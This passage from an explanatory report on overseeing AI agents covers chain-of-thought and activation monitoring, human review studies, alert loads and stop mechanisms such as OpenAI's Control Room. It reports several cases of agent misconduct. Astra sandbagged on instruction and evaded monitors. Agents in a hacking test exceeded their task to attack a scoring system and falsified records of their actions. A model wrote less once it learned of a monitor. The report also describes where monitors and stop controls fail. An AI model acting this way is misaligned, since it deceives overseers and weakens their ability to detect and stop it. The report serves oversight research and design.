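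Many harmful actions need hardly any reasoning. The agent in the database example can delete the wrong records without a plan. A model can also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, just by giving wrong answers. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on programming tasks and avoid detection, the chain-of-thought monitor caught none of the cases, and the first layer of OpenAI's own monitoring system caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

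The set of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. AISI's estimate of what a model can solve without written reasoning rose almost ninefold between Sol and Astra. The Astra figure may be too high, because the model might have seen some of the problems in training, but OpenAI saw the same trend in its own tests. Long reasoning is still reliably visible to a monitor when a task requires it.

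### What reasoning summaries leave out

Customers often can't read the chain of thought. Providers may instead show them a summary written by another model, partly to protect the original text from competitors. Suppose the agent's chain of thought before event 9 was "This login says prod, but staging isn't answering and I need a database." A summary might be "Selecting an available login." That summary would omit the agent's hesitation. It would also omit that the agent had seen the "prod" label, which matters for judging both the cause and the aim.

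A summary can also hide how much the model wrote. With Astra, a very short or empty reasoning chain is a warning that the monitor has little evidence to assess. A company that receives only summaries should at least record the number of reasoning tokens, if the provider supplies it.

AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity runs, where a monitor would have needed them most. A monitor should treat a missing summary as missing evidence and rely on the actions, perhaps with a lower threshold for alerts. AISI also found that Astra's raw reasoning was compressed and contained more phrases with unclear meanings than before. A fluent summary of such text would rely on guesses about its meaning, without the reader knowing.

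Even professional testers don't always get to see a model's original chain of thought. Apollo had no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.

The summarising model can also misjudge what it reads. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise transcripts. One transcript showed an agent submitting malicious code under a harmless description, but the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A model that writes a provider's reasoning summaries could easily make the same mistake, although METR's summaries were not of that kind.

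### METR's reading of motives in the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation is probably the most extensive public attempt to work out agents' aims from their logs. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' messages, files, and transcripts, which included the raw chain of thought. The agents had been taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

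Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers the test asked for, yet they kept going for days. According to their chains of thought, they continued because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. An investigator who saw only the tool calls could easily have concluded that the agents were still looking for answers.

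METR had its analysis agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack. All 100 joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
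| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scoring program, and less at stealing answers. The counts of 97 and 89 are too close to support this by themselves. A separate classification of each agent's main motive supports it better, with about 60% of agents classified as trying to understand the program and 30% as trying to steal answers. But METR thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

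METR reported that it didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully. The model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading account. METR also couldn't rerun the main model under changed conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to the reasons that appeared in the agents' text, but a weaker one to what the agents would have done if, for example, someone had told them how the scoring worked.

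The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found many direct statements of this knowledge and no agent that had decided the attack was part of the test. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried to do so.

METR also searched separately for deception and found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. That result is less certain, because a model that successfully hid such an intention would also leave few signs. The agents put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions but showed little interest in changing their reasoning, which makes the chains of thought more credible here. METR isn't sure why the agents behaved this way. A model that writes less when it learns of a monitor, as Astra did in the decoy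 test, would give investigators much less evidence.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form, it estimates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations at one token, and w and b are weights learned from labelled examples. If p exceeds a chosen limit, the probe raises an alert.

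A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasoning, so it can still give a signal when the chain of thought is empty or misleading. It is also fast and needs little compute, so it can run on every token. In the database example, a probe could respond while the model was still writing its proposal in event 8, before the connection existed.

A probe learns what to detect from its training examples. If all the harmful examples involve passwords and the harmless ones don't, the probe may only detect passwords, and it would then fire at event 7 regardless of the agent's aim. To check this, researchers need pairs of runs with the same actions but different aims. They can create such pairs by instructing a model to misbehave, but a model following instructions may differ internally from one that misbehaves without being told to.

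A probe also finds a correlation. To show that the activity it detects contributes to an action, researchers would have to change that activity and see whether the action changes. A probe's accuracy on one model may not carry over to the next, so a company would have to retest the probe after each model update.

The odds calculation shows how much a good probe could add. Suppose the probe fires in 90% of sessions with a harmful aim and 1% of the others. With prior odds of 1 to 999, an alert raises the probability of a harmful aim to about 8%. The alert and the copied password, which was 20 times more likely under the harmful aim, would together raise it to 64% only if the two were independent. If the probe fired because of the password, the probability would be much lower.

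In the Astra system card, OpenAI lists activation monitoring as one of the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that it is investigating, but gives no detection rates for it in the discussion of monitorability. In the company's later monitoring system, probes are only the first filter and a false alarm uses some computing time, so a probe can be useful without being right about the agent's aim.

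## How well people notice problems and step in

An alert helps only if someone reads it, understands it and acts on it. Companies can count how often people interrupt their agents, but they rarely know how often people should have interrupted them. Researchers can find out by planting errors and counting how many people miss them, but so far they have done this only with small groups and short tasks.

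### Interruptions in Claude Code

Experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching them.

A less reassuring reading is that even experienced users leave 91% of turns alone, and in two sessions out of five they have also given up the chance to refuse a command. We can't tell from the counts which reading is right, because nobody knows how many turns went wrong. Suppose that 10% of beginners' turns and 18% of experienced users' turns needed an interruption, and that nobody interrupted without cause. Both groups would then have caught half of their problems, and experienced users would have interrupted more often only because more of their turns went wrong. The groups may also differ in other ways, since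 people who gave up on the product early never reach 750 sessions.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, at least 19% came from users who had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

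A low interruption rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The agent can also stop by itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and 12% of its stops were requests for missing logins or access. A request like that at event 4 would have prevented the accident in the database example. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, so an operator can't assume that all is well just because the agent hasn't asked a question.

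### Approval fatigue

People asked to approve each step usually do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, and Willison calls the same problem confirmation fatigue.

Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would accept most of them, and the 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. The share of harmful requests that users accept would be better evidence, but it is much harder to obtain. Still, someone who has just clicked "approve" 13 times is poorly prepared to read the next request closely, especially if it looks like the others.

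Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, asks people far less often. A model checks the riskier actions and gives the agent a reason when it blocks one. Auto mode alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the model blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before reaching 20 false blocks, so auto mode should seldom interrupt users unnecessarily.

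The model also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic considers this better for people who had switched off approvals and arguably worse for those who read every request. Most users are probably in between, and for them the comparison depends on how many of the 52 actions they would have approved.

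### Four kinds of oversight among developers

Developers seem to put most of their effort into the periods before and after the agent works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found four kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | What developers do | In the database example |
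|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Write standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | Forbid all production databases |
| Planning together | Draft a plan with the agent and split up the task | Agree what to do if the login fails |
| Monitoring in real time | Read the log or reasoning during the work, and stop the agent | Notice event 9 before event 11 |
| Review afterwards | Read and test the result | Check which records are gone |

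The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards and rarely monitored it in real time. Most read the agent's reasoning only when they had a reason to, and the others skimmed it. They relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. This fits the Claude Code data, in which slowness was a common reason to interrupt. But the delete command in event 11 follows the connection within half a minute, so the timing would not look odd.

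Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers skipped monitoring because they had split the work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly. If so, people may watch more closely now that some runs last for hours, or they may find monitoring even less practical. The interviews are too old to show which, and they cover mostly experienced users at one company.

Some developers took a shortcut in their reviews by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. This would fail in the database example, because a plan to connect to the staging database and delete old test records would look fine even after the agent had connected somewhere else.

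### Finding errors that nothing points to

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find an agent's mistakes when nothing alerts them. Their 36 participants, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it contained an error that the check missed. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

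They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The other attempts failed at different points:

| How far participants got | Hidden errors, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Understood that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

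(They fixed two more without going through these steps, one of them by reading the code directly.)

The biggest drop is between the first two rows. People did check, but often by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Those checks could miss this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, the participant had a result on the screen that revealed the problem but didn't understand what it meant.

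Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixing 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements with smart glasses to see whether these could show when someone had stopped paying attention. People who found an error appeared to move their eyes less, but the differences disappeared or even reversed among the 16 participants who found one hidden error and missed the other. Heart and breathing measurements didn't help either. The clearest difference was that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though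 part of that gap must come from the fixing itself.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

These exercises were short, and four of every six tasks contained an error. In the earlier example of a company with 10 bad sessions in 100,000, operators would have far less reason to expect problems and would probably notice a smaller share of them.

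### A clearer display with the same number of misses

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried several displays intended to improve oversight of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft, in three studies of 12 people each.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

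The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linking its claims to screenshots, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this ranking is only suggestive, and the participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process, which is what the flowchart showed, looked reasonable.

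For the third study, the researchers built a new display that marked each requirement in the specification as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
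| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They did slightly better with the new display only because they rejected two correct answers when using the ordinary one. The new display may have helped people find errors faster, but with so few participants the difference could be chance. It also seems to have made people more confident when they were wrong.

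The green ticks beside the requirements may be the cause. The researchers filled in the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a tick. An operator who saw "correct database: ✓" at event 9 would be worse off than one who saw nothing.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

The two experiments above concern finished work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to live supervision. Dark patterns are page designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a consent box already ticked. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing eight others, with a different dark pattern in each task. They could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

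Supervising an agent helped people a good deal against some patterns. They avoided harmful default settings in 33% of cases when working alone and 80% when supervising, and trick questions in 45% and 82%. Tang and colleagues' table shows an improvement with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, no change in four where everybody already avoided the pattern, and a decline in two, although they write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14. Each percentage is based on roughly 11 people. Some of the improvement may also be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it had avoided more dark patterns than the other agents they tested.

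Participants avoided more manipulation when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed less of it. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Many ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. An operator can likewise prevent harm without understanding the problem, but will also stop some good work.

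Tang and colleagues attribute the lower awareness to attentional tunnelling, in which people followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One participant, whose agent had picked a product, "did not even see other ones". The screen also made the agent harder to follow by showing its plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight people described switching back and forth, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. In the database example, an operator who follows each step closely could likewise check that the connection succeeded and never ask whether the file contained a second login.

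### Vigilance and complacency

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally took a double step. They watched for two hours and missed more of the double steps after the first half hour.

Nobody in the agent studies kept watch for that long, so this decline is untested in people monitoring agents. It could be smaller for them, because an agent's log stays on the screen and an operator can reread it, whereas Mackworth's double step was gone in a moment. It could also be larger, because the double step was unmistakable to anyone looking at it, but several of Dissanayake's participants looked straight at the evidence of an error without recognising it.

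Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that automation leaves people to step in when the machine fails, but takes away the routine work that would keep them able to do so. Developers already describe something like this. Those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found code harder to review because they hadn't written it, and one person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were getting rusty. These are impressions, and establishing a loss of skill would require testing the same developers over months or years.

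In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little. They concluded that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners and can't be overcome by practice alone.

This research probably carries over best, because engineers start agents so that they can do something else, and the drop from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 after a single correct task looks like complacency. But Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had done, and the share of hidden errors participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice with the tasks may explain some of this increase, but specific feedback about missed errors may work better than general experience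 with agents, which didn't help.

### How many agents one operator can watch

Oil refineries and chemical plants have had to limit how many alarms they send to one person. EEMUA, an association of industrial companies that use engineering equipment, describes overloaded control-room operators as a frequent factor in industrial disasters. The fourth edition of its guide EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, came out in 2024. ABB, an engineering company, summarises the guide's advice as fewer than one alarm per operator in ten minutes during normal operation. The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 builds on the guide, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). Emerson, which makes control systems, gives example targets of one to two alarms in ten minutes and fewer than 288 a day.

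If an operator can take A alerts an hour and each agent causes a alerts an hour, the operator can watch

n = A / a

agents. Suppose that, after filtering, each agent causes one alert in ten hours of work. At one alert every ten minutes, A is 6 and a is 0.1, so one person could watch 60 agents.

| Each agent causes one alert every | Agents at 6 alerts an hour | Agents at 12 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
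| Hour | 6 | 12 |
| 10 hours | 60 | 120 |
| 100 hours | 600 | 1,200 |

The right-hand column is too optimistic if each alert takes five minutes to review, as in the earlier example with two monitors. Twelve alerts would fill the whole hour, and because alerts don't arrive at even intervals, the operator would fall further and further behind. If alerts arrive at random and each takes s minutes, the average wait before the operator can start on a new one is

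W = s × ρ / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that alerts take up. With 60 agents, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 2.5 minutes. With 90 agents, ρ is 0.75 and the wait is 7.5 minutes.

Even the shorter wait is far longer than the 25 seconds between event 9 and event 11. Sixty agents per operator is therefore realistic only if the harness holds risky actions until the operator has decided. With 1,000 agents, the company in the example would need 17 operators on duty at all times.

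Agents can also fail at the same time. If a login service broke and all 60 agents raised an alert within a few minutes, the operator would face five hours of reviews. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Grouping alerts that share a cause would turn these 60 alerts into one item on the operator's screen.

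The plant figures are best treated as an upper limit for agents. In a well-run plant, an alarm means that the operator has to act, whereas 70% of the alerts in the two-monitor example were false. According to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, operators at an Australian gas plant routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, before an explosion there killed two people in 1998. That is only two or three alarms in ten minutes, little more than Emerson's target and below the 432 a day at which it recommends action. Operators can ignore alarms even at this rate if they have learned that the alarms don't matter.

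### What to put on the operator's screen

No study has yet tested a complete display for people who supervise many agents through a working day. The experiments do suggest what to put first. People missed errors when they judged whether the agent's steps looked sensible, and did better, at least in the small comparison of summaries, when the screen set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. For event 9, the operator could first see this:

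| Item | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requested target | Staging database | Engineer's message, event 1 |
| Actual target | Production database | Address that the harness looked up |
| Agent's assumption | Either login in the file would do | Inferred from events 7 to 9 |
| Alternative | A staging login in the same file | Event 7 |
| Effect so far | Connected, nothing deleted | Events 9 and 10 |
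| Unknown | Whether a recent backup exists | No record |

The first two rows put the conflict side by side, so the operator doesn't have to remember event 1 while reading event 9. The alternative guards against tunnelling by bringing in something the agent didn't choose. The source column responds to the misleading green ticks. It should show whether the harness looked up a fact or the agent reported it, because facts the harness looked up deserve more trust. For anything nobody has checked, "unknown" is better than an empty space, which people may take for good news.

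Below this, one line per step is enough for most of the log, if each line expands to show the full event. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants found the complete trace tiring, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else, but they still needed it to check details. The line should give the action, its target and any stated reason, so that the operator doesn't have to match two panels. The agent's plan should go further down, under its own heading, because people tend to read it as a record of what happened.

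Automatic test results need similar care. An operator who reads "All tests passed" may stop looking for problems. A more specific message, such as "Tests passed; none covers refunds", would help them see where to look next. Dissanayake and colleagues propose displays of this kind but haven't tested them. Such messages are also difficult to produce, because a program has to work out which requirements the tests leave out.

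The screen should interrupt people only when they have a decision to make. Good times to ask for review are just before an irreversible action, when the target differs from the one in the request, and when an agent is repeatedly blocked. Another is right after a visible failure, since people seem to look most carefully then, and a request an hour later may come too late to benefit from that care. Ordinary file reads should not trigger a request, even though a few will turn out to matter.

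How an alert interrupts the operator should depend on its priority. Emerson's example targets give about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. At one alert every ten minutes, an operator would see 48 in an eight-hour shift, two or three of them high priority. Those could sound an alarm and cover part of the screen, while the rest could wait in a list until the operator finishes the current review.

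## Stopping, pausing and resuming an agent

Suppose an operator sees the alert about event 9 and decides at 3:50 to stop the agent. The agent connected to the production database ten seconds earlier, the model is still writing the delete command, and the harness will send it at 4:05. Some kinds of interruption would prevent the deletion, and others would take effect only after it.

### Six places to interrupt an agent

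| Interruption | What stops | What can continue | Delay | What has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Only what the model agrees to stop | Everything else | Until the next model call | The model and the harness |
| Pause in the harness | Further steps | The current step and programs already running | Until the step ends, unless the harness can cancel it | The harness |
| Block on tool calls | New calls of the blocked kind | Other tools and calls already running | Almost none once the block is in place | The harness or gateway |
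| Withdrawal of credentials | New logins | Connections already open | Seconds to hours | The service that checks the login |
| Refusal of model output | New decisions by the model | Commands and programs already running | Up to 35 seconds in OpenAI's system | The software that runs the model |
| Ending the process or its network access | The harness, or its connections | Work on other machines | Usually seconds | The operating system or network |

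The message is the only method that depends on the model following it. A pause works only if the harness is working properly, which is a weakness if the agent can edit the harness's settings. The last three methods work even if the harness is broken, but they are more likely to leave a job half finished.

### Messages and pauses

Inspect is open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute for testing models and agents. The institute's *Agent Intervention* explains how an operator can connect to a running agent and send it messages. In Inspect, a turn is one model call and the tool calls it produces, and each message reaches the agent at the start of its next turn. A message sent at 3:50 would therefore arrive at 4:20, after the delete command. The model might also ignore the message, as models have done with shutdown instructions in some experiments.

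A pause in OpenHands has the same timing problem. When the operator requests one, the harness adds a pause event to the log and stops before the next step. A step includes the model call and the resulting tool calls, so a pause requested at 3:50 would also take effect at 4:20. The conversation and files would be intact and the agent could resume later, but the customer records would be gone. This kind of pause is much more useful for an agent that is slow or confused than for one that is about to do damage.

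Inspect also lets the operator press Escape to interrupt a model call or tool call in progress. Pressing it at 3:50 would stop the model before it finished writing the delete command. Another key cancels a single tool call and lets the turn continue, which would help with the two-minute connection attempt in event 3. A third key ends the whole test run, and the operator chooses whether to score it or record it as an error.

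Some of these controls work only if the agent's loop supports them. If a custom agent lacks this support, the operator can watch the events and cancel a tool call or the whole run, but can't send a message or use Escape. A company should check which controls the agent supports before starting it, because a live feed can give the impression that the operator is in control.

Cancelling a job can be slow for a similar reason. Galtea's *Cancel a job* describes how cancellation works in a product for testing AI systems. A cancelled job still in the queue never runs. A job that has started detects the cancellation signal at its next checkpoint, then creates no further sessions, but the existing ones remain. If the checkpoints were ten minutes apart, stopping the job could take up to ten minutes.

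### Holding a tool call for approval

In OpenHands, a confirmation policy can require an operator's approval for every action, for none, or only for those above a chosen level of risk. When an action needs approval, the harness records it and waits. If the operator rejects it, the model receives the reason and can try something else.

The model that proposes an action can also rate its risk, but that would be a poor safeguard in the database example. The agent believes it is deleting old test records from a staging database, so it might well rate the command as low risk. A fixed rule that looks up the database's address would hold the command regardless of what the agent believed.

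Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, calls such a hold an interrupt. Either the tool or code that runs before it can raise an interrupt, giving a name and a reason. The agent's loop then ends and returns the interrupt to the program that started the agent. That program asks a person for a decision and restarts the agent with the answer. If the program saves the agent's state, the answer can come a day later without anything running in the meantime.

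When the model requests several tool calls at once, an interrupt holds only the call that raised it, and the others still run. After the person answers, the interrupted code runs again from its beginning. If a refund tool emailed the customer and then asked for approval, the customer would get the email twice. To avoid this, the tool should ask for approval before it does anything else.

### Credentials, processes and network connections

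At 3:50, changing the production password would not save the records, because the agent is already logged in. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, changing a password blocks new logins with the old one but leaves existing connections open. An administrator would also have to end the agent's session or remove the login's permission to delete records, which would work because the database checks permissions for every command.

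Withdrawing an agent's access token may not stop the agent immediately, because many online services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer. If tokens last an hour, the agent may be able to use one for most of an hour after the company tries to withdraw it. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay but require more frequent renewal. To cut off all access, the company also has to know every login the agent holds, including any the agent found in a configuration file.

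Ending the agent's process before 4:05 would prevent the deletion. An operating system can send a program a request to exit, which gives it time to save its work, or end it by force. Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on many servers, by default waits up to 30 seconds between the request and the forced end. With only 15 seconds left, the operator would have to skip the request. Ending only the harness may leave programs it started still running, so it is better to run the agent in a container (an isolated group of processes) and end the whole container.

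Once the harness has sent the delete command, ending the process or cutting the network may not stop the deletion. PostgreSQL doesn't normally check whether the sender is still connected while it runs a command, so it would probably finish the deletion. The operator would have to cancel the command in the database. Cutting the network is more useful when an agent is copying data to an outside server, although it can also cut off the event stream the operator is reading.

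### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI built a stop mechanism into its inference engine, the software that runs its models on the company's processors. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job using a model on the company's research infrastructure. Each job, such as a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task, gets the model's output from the inference engine.

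ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job registers with Control Room under an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to run, and receives an identifier.
2. The job attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
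4. If it may, the model generates its reply and the engine returns it to the job.
5. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The engine refuses the job's next request, so the job gets no more output from the model.

A stop order applies to every model and engine the job uses, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. If hundreds of agents share a job's identifier, a single order stops them all. This would help greatly against a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but harmless agents in the same job also lose their model.

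In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains why OpenAI put the check in the inference engines. Many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often, so a stop function there could easily break, but the company uses far fewer versions of the code that runs its models. Because the check is in the engines, an experiment with a serious bug can lose access to the model even if it ignores the stop order. This protection depends on every engine making the check, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches for engines that run without Control Room or have it switched off.

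The stop can take up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's explanation that the system caches authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. This means it reuses a recent authorisation instead of checking again each time.

Suppose an engine receives 1,000 requests a second from 70 jobs. If it asked about each request, Control Room would have to answer 1,000 questions a second from that engine alone. If it kept each answer for 35 seconds, there would be only 70/35, or two, questions a second. But a job that Control Room stopped just after giving permission could keep using the model until the stored answer expired. (These numbers are made up, and OpenAI's 35 seconds may include other delays.)

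OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room could send each stop order to the engines immediately instead of waiting for them to check in. The engines would still need to check regularly in case an order got lost.

Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks or somebody disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. An agent that attacked Control Room to avoid being stopped would therefore lose its access to the model. When OpenAI announced the system, this already applied to all research jobs with frontier models, and the company expected to cover the rest within days.

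Refusing model output doesn't stop the job's own code, so a script that an agent started earlier could go on copying files. The harness may also still run tool calls from a reply it has already received. In the database example, the engine approves the request for event 10 at 3:45, before the operator decides to stop, and the next request is for event 12. Unless the engine also cut off replies in progress, even an instant stop at 3:50 would let the deletion go ahead and block only the message telling the engineer that the old test records were gone.

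Control Room also doesn't cover the systems that serve ChatGPT and other products to customers. Raj reports that these are more centralised and have their own procedures for taking models offline, but OpenAI hasn't published how long those procedures take. Control Room can't block output from another company's model either. In the September incident, when a model in training reached the internet, its agent used the connection to question an outside chatbot.

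All the performance figures come from OpenAI. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, notes that the company hasn't said how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

### Two delays compared

In the database example, 25 seconds pass between the connection and the delete command. A stop that took the full 35 seconds would come ten seconds too late, not counting the time needed for the event to reach the operator and for the operator to read the alert and decide. The only dependable protection is to hold the delete command until a rule or a person has approved it.

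When an agent does harm over hours or days, the speed of the stop matters much less. As an illustration, take OpenAI's August targets of 30 minutes to raise an alert and 30 minutes to decide, and add the 35 seconds:

1,800 + 1,800 + 35 = 3,635 seconds.

The final 35 seconds, after the stop order, are less than 1% of the total time. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take about 360 actions over the whole period, only three or four of them in those 35 seconds. If the system paused the agent automatically as soon as it raised the alert, the agent would take only about 180 actions.

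The total combines the limits for different stages, and OpenAI has not presented it as a forecast. Many alerts arrive sooner. The 35 seconds matter more for large jobs. If 1,200 agents each acted every ten seconds, they would take 4,200 actions between the stop order and the last moment they could use the model.

The September incident shows how long a decision can take. The alert reached a person within minutes, but CIOL reports that the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. The monitoring system had not stopped the run automatically, as people had expected it to, and there was confusion about whether it should have. If OpenAI had then needed another 35 seconds to enforce the stop, that would have added about 0.4% to the delay.

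Control Room lets a monitor stop a job directly, which could prevent some of this confusion. Someone still has to decide in advance which alerts should trigger a stop and who may order one when the monitor doesn't.

### Work that the agent leaves unfinished

An agent can stop between two steps that belong together. If it has sent a payment but has received no confirmation, the money may or may not have moved. A euro instant transfer normally reaches the recipient within ten seconds, and the sender can't simply call it back. The operator should first ask the bank for the payment's status. If the agent attached a unique identifier to the payment and the bank uses it to detect duplicates, repeating the request with the same identifier won't pay twice.

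A database migration can also stop halfway. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customers to a new table in batches of 1,000, copying each batch and then deleting it from the old table. If it stops after copying the fourth batch but before deleting it, those 1,000 customers are in both tables, and an invoicing program that reads both might bill them twice.

Databases can prevent some of these problems by grouping changes into a transaction. If the agent stops before the transaction is complete, the database cancels every change in it. PostgreSQL can do this for most changes to a database's structure. MySQL makes each structural change permanent immediately, so an operator who stops a migration partway may have to repair the database by hand.

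When a task involves several systems, no single transaction can cover it. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed giving each step T a compensating step C that undoes its effect. If the work stops after step j, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

An agent handling an order might reserve the goods, charge the card and email a confirmation. To undo this, the company would email a correction, refund the payment and release the goods. The customer would still have received two confusing emails, so the result is not the same as if the order had never been placed. Some steps, such as sending a customer list to a supplier, have no compensating step.

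The agent that made the mistake is usually a poor choice to undo it. If it still treats the database it changed as the staging database, it may restore the wrong records. A person or a fixed program should do the repair, using the event stream to find out which steps took effect.

Stopping an agent may leave its sub-agents running, so the operator has to check them separately. The operator can find them through the parent links in the trace. An agent may also have scheduled a program to run later or started work on an outside service. These won't appear among the running agents, so the operator has to search the tool calls for them.

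### Keeping evidence and resuming

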